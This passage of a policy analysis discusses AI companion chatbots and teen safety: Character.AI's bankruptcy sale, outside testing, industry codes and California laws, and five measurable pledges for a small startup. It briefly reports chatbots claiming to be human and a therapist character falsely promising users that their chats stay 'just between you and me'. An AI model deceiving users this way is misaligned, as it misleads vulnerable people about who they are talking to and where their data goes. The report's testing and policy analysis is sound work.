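Character.AI settled several of the lawsuits in early 2026 and filed for bankruptcy that October. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The ban may have contributed by driving users away, but the company had also faced years of lawsuits and investigations.

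Character.AI's bankruptcy tests whether a voluntary safety measure can outlast the company that adopted it. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a filing by 40 attorneys general. They warned that the company's limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them.

The states were also worried about users' chats. Character.AI held more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). Many of the conversations dealt with self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and the proposed sale included the company's own risk scores for some users. Its privacy policy had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. The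 states said the deal would not bind the buyer to that policy.

On 2 December Character.ai named the winning bidder for its chatbot business, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which was formed less than three weeks earlier with backing from an investment firm. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the buyer is committed to keeping the company's safety and privacy standards, and that no accounts or data belonging to under-18s will transfer. A court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

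The exclusion of minors' accounts is a condition of the sale, so a court could enforce it. The commitment to keep the safety standards was made in a press release, like most of the industry's promises. In Australia, the new rules would limit how far the buyer could loosen the age checks. Elsewhere, whether the ban on minors lasts may depend on whether the buyer wants teenagers back.

### What outside testers have found

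Anyone with an account can test a chatbot, so AI companions are easier to check than chemical plants. But the published tests from 2026 are few and mostly small.

In November 2026 a law academic asked several chatbots whether they were human. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that two characters on Character.AI said yes, one of them while playing Oscar Wilde. A chatbot on Nastia, a smaller companion app, said it was "not quite human". Some users may understand that a character is staying in role, but a lonely or confused user who sincerely asks needs a true answer.

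Consumer groups found a more worrying example when they tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist. It promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me", according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. But Character.AI told eSafety that it used people's conversations to improve its models, and a year later it put those conversations up for sale. No executive had approved the chatbot's promise, but the company had built the product that made it. A company's safety page can be accurate while its chatbots tell users something different.

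Larger companies do not necessarily do better. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A small competitor would need to take the same test before using such a result to promote its own safety.

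Tests like these can show that a failure is possible, but they seldom show how common it is. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply in one of every 500 conversations about suicide, a tester who holds 100 such conversations has only an 18 percent chance of seeing one. The tester would need about 1,500 conversations for a 95 percent chance. On a service with thousands of characters, the result would also depend on which ones the tester chose. The companies have the records to make a proper estimate, and Character.AI and Chai told eSafety that they already measure something similar.

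## What would make a consumer AI startup's pledge credible and likely to spread?

A consumer AI startup's pledge is credible if someone outside the company produces the figures and the company loses something if it breaks the pledge. The pledge is most likely to spread if outsiders can work out the same figures for competitors, or if the law already requires every competitor to collect them. The industry schemes available in late 2026 do neither. Starting in July 2027, California laws will require companies to collect much of the information but will let them keep most of it private.

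### What the industry schemes ask for

BBB National Programs, the non-profit that runs the advertising industry's NAD, wants to write a voluntary code for chatbots that children use. Engle makes the organisation's case in *AI Chatbot Companions*, arguing that AI companies can agree on standards without waiting for legislators, and that one company's safeguards are not enough because children can switch to another app.

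The project, called the AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative, had no code in May 2026. The slide deck *AI Companion Tech Governance* (Engle, Atleson and Evans, 2026) proposes two phases. Companies and experts would first draft safeguards, including ways to measure how common harms are. The project would then persuade companies to adopt the safeguards and create an outside body to hold them to account. The slides list participants by type, such as chatbot developers and child psychologists, but name no company. The project's web page, the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative*, also names none and invites companies to fill in a form and arrange a phone call.

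The same centre has already written principles for AI used in hiring. According to BBB National Programs' *Emerging Programs and Initiatives*, employers and software vendors certify their own compliance, using a document titled "Independent Certification Protocols". If the chatbot project also relies on self-certification, a startup that joins will get a common format but no outside check.

Voluntary schemes have gone further on child sexual abuse material. Thorn, a child protection non-profit, and All Tech Is Human wrote "safety by design" principles for building, releasing and maintaining generative AI models. Thorn encouraged signatories to publish regular progress reports, according to *Transparency reporting for generative AI*, guidance from the Tech Coalition, an association that technology companies fund.

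The Tech Coalition recommends that every company publish how much abuse material it acted on, how many accounts it acted against and how many reports it sent to the authorities. It also suggests reporting the results of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, separately from ordinary use. Otherwise, thorough testing would make a company's users look worse than they are.

The guidance cites reports from six companies as examples. Five of them, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, are very large, and only Stability AI, which makes image generators, is close to being a small firm. None specialises in AI companions. Companies choose which figures to report, and the guidance provides for no outside check or penalty.

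### What California will require

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, already makes companies publish their protocol for users who mention suicide. From 1 July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data on its website. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) lists the contents of these reports as the company's protocols and the number of times it referred users to crisis services. It does not list the number of users or conversations, so the counts will be as hard to compare as the ones eSafety collected.

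According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, anyone injured by a breach of SB 243 can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026, and most of it takes effect in July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Companies that let children use their chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new version and publish a child safety policy. They must also limit children to an hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. The law has no exemption for small companies. A company that bars children avoids most of these duties, but it must still check ages and publicly explain how.

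Independent auditors must check compliance, and the lead auditor signs the report under penalty of perjury. A startup would struggle to buy a more serious check on its own. But like the Responsible Care auditors, these auditors examine whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, so a company could pass even if its chatbot gives harmful replies.

The public will see little of this. The child safety policy has to give only a "high-level description" of the company's safeguards. The company must summarise its test results in the risk assessment, but does not have to publish the assessment. The state's attorney general can ask for an audit report only for cause, and must then keep it confidential.

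| Scheme | What companies publish | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBB initiative | Nothing yet | An outside body, if companies agree | Undecided |
| Tech Coalition guidance | Whatever figures they choose | Nobody outside | No penalty |
| SB 243 | Suicide protocol, and yearly referral counts through the state | The state receives the counts | Injured users can sue |
| SB 1119 | Child safety policy | Independent auditors, in private | Prosecutors and injured children can sue |

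Much of SB 1119 came from a ballot measure proposed in January 2026 by a large company, OpenAI, and one of its critics, Common Sense Media. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have made companies publish child safety policies and undergo independent audits. OpenAI and Common Sense Media paused the campaign after child safety groups objected that the issue belonged in the legislature, and legislators then built on the measure's framework.

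### Industry standards or legal duties

ITIF, a Washington think tank, supports crisis referrals but opposes age checks for every user, time limits and a general duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm). It expects a vague duty to lead to expensive lawsuits. Companies that feared being sued might block conversations about suicide or eating disorders that could help a teenager. ITIF would rather have industry coalitions write common standards, building on steps such as Meta's rule that parents must approve teenagers' chats with AI characters.

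Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a duty of care because companies can quietly drop voluntary safeguards that get in the way of growth, and teenagers can move to apps with fewer of them. It also calls for companies to publish the results of child safety tests. It cites a report that companies had kept only half of their 2023 promises to the White House. If that figure comes from the study by Wang and colleagues, it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because that study measured what companies had made public, and they may have done more.

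The history of Responsible Care and of food advertising supports Americans for Responsible Innovation's view that voluntary codes don't work by themselves. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, also found that social media companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective. ITIF's worry about lawsuits has some support too. In Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash, a higher penalty made some firms publish everything and others publish nothing.

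Both sides could probably accept a rule requiring companies to publish test results if a bad result were not by itself grounds for a lawsuit. Until such a law exists, a startup that publishes its results takes the legal risk alone.

### Turning a slogan into five promises

Suppose a startup with 20 employees and annual revenue of $3 million runs a companion app that 40,000 teenagers use. Its website carries the slogan "We take teen safety seriously", which nobody could prove or disprove. The startup could replace the slogan with five promises, the first due on 30 April 2027, two months before California's new duties begin.

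| Promise | Measure and denominator | Date | Outside checker | If the startup fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point teenagers in crisis to help | Share of 600 scripted test conversations in which the chatbot offers a crisis line in its next reply | 30 days after each quarter | Clinicians who write the scripts and keep them secret | Below 95%, under-18s lose open-ended chat until a new round passes |
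| Report how often it refers teenagers to crisis services | Referrals per 10,000 teenage conversations | 30 days after each quarter | Auditor, who compares the count with the one sent to the state | Loses $10,000 of a deposit |
| Report harmful replies | Harmful replies in 1,500 random teenage conversations about self-harm | 30 days after each quarter | Reviewers who draw the sample themselves | Above 1 in 250 over a year, under-18s lose open-ended chat |
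| Publish its safety audit | Requirements met, out of those the auditor examined | 30 days after the auditor signs | The auditor | Loses $10,000 of the deposit |
| Give notice before weakening a promise | Days of notice for every change | 90 days before the change | A charity that keeps dated copies | Loses the whole deposit |

A law firm could hold the deposit, say $60,000, and pay any forfeited money to a crisis line. The money should not go to the charity that keeps the copies, because the charity would then profit from finding fault.

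A test with too few conversations can pass an unsafe chatbot or fail a safe one. Suppose a chatbot's true rate of offering a crisis line is 93 percent, which is below the threshold. It would pass a round of 100 conversations 29 percent of the time, but a round of 600 only about 3 percent of the time. A chatbot with a true rate of 97 percent would fail 8 percent of the 100-conversation rounds and fewer than 1 percent of the 600-conversation rounds.

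The testers also need a definition of a crisis. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) analyses a California bill that defines a "credible crisis expression" as a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others, judged in context and not by keywords alone. The bill would also have the chatbot stop talking after a second such statement within 72 hours until a person had reviewed the conversation. A startup could adopt the definition more easily than the pause, because keeping one reviewer on duty every hour of the week takes more than four full-time employees, about a fifth of this company.

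Harmful replies are harder to measure in real conversations than in scripted ones. If the chatbot gives a harmful reply in one of every 500 conversations about self-harm, reviewers would find three in a quarter's sample on average, but could easily find one or six. The penalty for this promise therefore depends on a whole year's results.

The startup could also improve the rate by counting harmless conversations as conversations about self-harm. Suppose teenagers have 3,600 conversations about self-harm in a quarter, and seven contain a harmful reply, or about one in 514. If the startup's software also counts 3,600 harmless conversations, the rate falls to about one in 1,029 without making any teenager safer. The reviewers should therefore decide which conversations count.

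SB 1119 limits how companies can share children's personal information, so the startup would need legal advice before showing anyone these conversations. The reviewers might have to read copies with the names removed, on the startup's own computers.

The promise to give notice responds to concerns about other companies. Chai's helpful text for users in danger may have disappeared without an announcement, and the states objected that a buyer of Character.AI could reverse its limits on minors. The startup could put the promise in its terms of service so that customers could enforce it as a contract, but a bankruptcy court might still let a buyer escape it.

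### What competitors could copy, and what could end up in court

The two sets of outside reviews would cost the most. If a scripted conversation takes ten minutes and reading a real one takes four, each promise would require 100 hours of work a quarter. At $100 an hour, both would cost $80,000 a year, or 2.7 percent of the startup's revenue. A competitor with Chai's announced annual revenue of $68 million would pay about 0.1 percent of its revenue. It would not need to review more conversations, because a sample's precision depends on its size and hardly at all on the number of users. That weakens the usual objection that a small firm's method would not work for a large one.

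| Promise | Cost for a competitor to copy | Lawsuit risk | Risk of unfair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis tests | About $40,000 a year | Moderate | Low, if everyone faces the same scripts |
| Referral rate | Almost nothing | Low | High |
| Harmful replies | About $40,000 a year, plus access to private chats | High | Moderate |
| Safety audit | Almost nothing | Moderate | Low |
| Notice of changes | A few hours of a lawyer's time | Low if kept | None |

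Competitors could publish their own referral rates and audits at almost no extra cost, because California law will require them to count referrals and produce the audit anyway. SB 1119 keeps an audit report confidential once the attorney general has it, but apparently leaves a company free to publish its own copy. Once every company that serves children in California has an audit, one that withheld it couldn't claim that it had never measured what a competitor publishes.

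The referral rate takes little work to report but is easy to misread. An app that attracts lonely teenagers will make more referrals than a homework app, and better detection also raises the rate, as it does with user reports. The startup should publish the rate next to its score on the scripted tests, which measures how good its detection is.

Lawsuits are a serious risk for any company in this business. Engle and colleagues counted more than 25 private cases over mental health harms from chatbots by May 2026. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the main legal theories that families use: companies knew about the dangers and failed to warn users, released chatbots without adequate safety evaluations, and marketed them as safe while concealing the risks.

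A company that publishes bad figures is harder to accuse of concealment, but the figures make it easier to prove that the company knew about the problem. Suppose the startup reports scoring 96 percent on its crisis tests, and teenagers express suicidal thoughts in 3,600 conversations a quarter. A lawyer could estimate that the chatbot failed to offer a crisis line in 144 of those conversations each quarter. At $1,000 in damages each, the startup would owe $576,000 a year, nearly a fifth of its revenue. A court might well reject the claim, because SB 243 requires companies to maintain a protocol and does not say that every reply must be perfect. Plaintiffs would also have to show that they were injured. But any cautious lawyer will raise the risk of such a claim before the startup publishes anything.

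Staying vague also has risks. JCOTS describes a case in which New Mexico's attorney general won a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms. A startup could face a similar accusation if it claims on its website to take teen safety seriously while its private tests show that its product is unsafe for teens.

The startup can reduce the risk by promising to publish a result instead of promising a good one. It can keep a promise to publish even in a bad quarter. Chai's assurance about preventing self-harm is a promise of a good result, so a single death could make it look false.

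Until now, a company could limit its legal risk by measuring as little as possible, since a court can order it to hand over the records it has. SB 1119 makes this harder for companies that serve children by requiring them to document their risk assessments. If the results will exist anyway and may come out in court, publishing them first looks less reckless.

### How the practice could reach other companies

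The scripted tests have the best chance of spreading because anyone with an account can run them without competitors' consent. At $10,000 a round, clinicians could run the same 600 conversations on nine competitors for $90,000 and publish all ten scores together. Readers could then compare the startup's score with the others, and competitors could no longer avoid comparison by not publishing their own results.

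The startup shouldn't pay for tests of its rivals, since readers would suspect the results. Common Sense Media would be a better choice to run them. For *Google Search*, its testers used accounts set up as children to examine Google's AI search features between 19 May and 1 July 2026. Working with a company does not seem to have softened its judgment, since it worked with OpenAI on the ballot measure that January but rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk in October. The BBB initiative could also adopt the scripts, since its first phase calls for ways of measuring how common harms are.

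App stores already have a role under AB 1043, which Newsom signed in October 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025). Apps ask the app store or the phone's operating system for a user's age bracket, and SB 1119 directs chatbot companies to rely on the answer. ITIF prefers a simpler system in which parents set a child flag once on each device. Under either system, a store could add a field to its submission form for a link to the company's latest audit. Checking that the link works would take seconds and would not require the store to judge whether the app is safe. The store would still be tempted to be lenient with its most popular apps, and Google would have to require the same link from its own chatbot.

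A law could go further than a voluntary pledge. Virginia's HB 635 would have required companies to publish an anonymised list of incidents, their safety test findings and quarterly figures, such as how often their chatbots directed users to mental health services. Legislators sent the bill for study instead of passing it, and in August 2026 JCOTS recommended reintroducing legislation that makes transparency compulsory. A 20-person company that already published such figures would be useful evidence against the American Innovators Network's argument that one of California's bills would cost startups too much.

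Another Virginia bill, SB 796, covered only operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide. A startup below that threshold would be exempt while its larger competitors had to report, so it could gain customers by voluntarily publishing its own figures if they compared well.

A startup that campaigns for a law may also get one that leaves out its largest competitors. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in six states and found that five of them exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could leave Google's and Meta's chatbots uncovered. Most of the bills also limited who could sue. Google supported three of the bills and suggested changes to Hawaii's at a hearing. The similar wording suggests someone coordinated the bills but doesn't prove Google wrote them. An official at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include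 Google, said he had not seen any model bill. In California, according to JCOTS, industry representatives obtained exemptions in SB 243 for smart speakers and video games, and several advocacy groups withdrew their support.

The argument over exemptions is partly about what counts as an AI companion. ITIF thinks laws should separate apps built for relationships from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, to avoid burdening harmless products. JCOTS found the distinction meaningless for policy, because people also use general chatbots for companionship and the same technology causes the harm. A small firm's pledge would do more good if it covered both kinds of product. A survey cited by JCOTS found that 64 percent of American teenagers used chatbots, many times the share of Australian children who told eSafety that they had used an AI companion.

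State chatbot laws are spreading quickly. JCOTS counted 16 states with such laws by the end of July 2026. Several of the laws are modelled on California's SB 243, so a good reporting format in California could spread to other states. Penalties already differ, however. Protzmann's *AI Chatbot Companions* reports that Oregon lets injured people sue for $1,000 per violation, while Georgia can fine companies up to $10,000 for each knowing violation.

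Congress could undo some of this. The House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act in June 2026. According to ITIF, it includes the SAFE BOTs Act, which JCOTS says would stop states from passing laws on the same matters. If that provision became law and courts applied it to California, companies might no longer have to count referrals or pay for audits. The startup could keep publishing, but its competitors could again say they had never measured.
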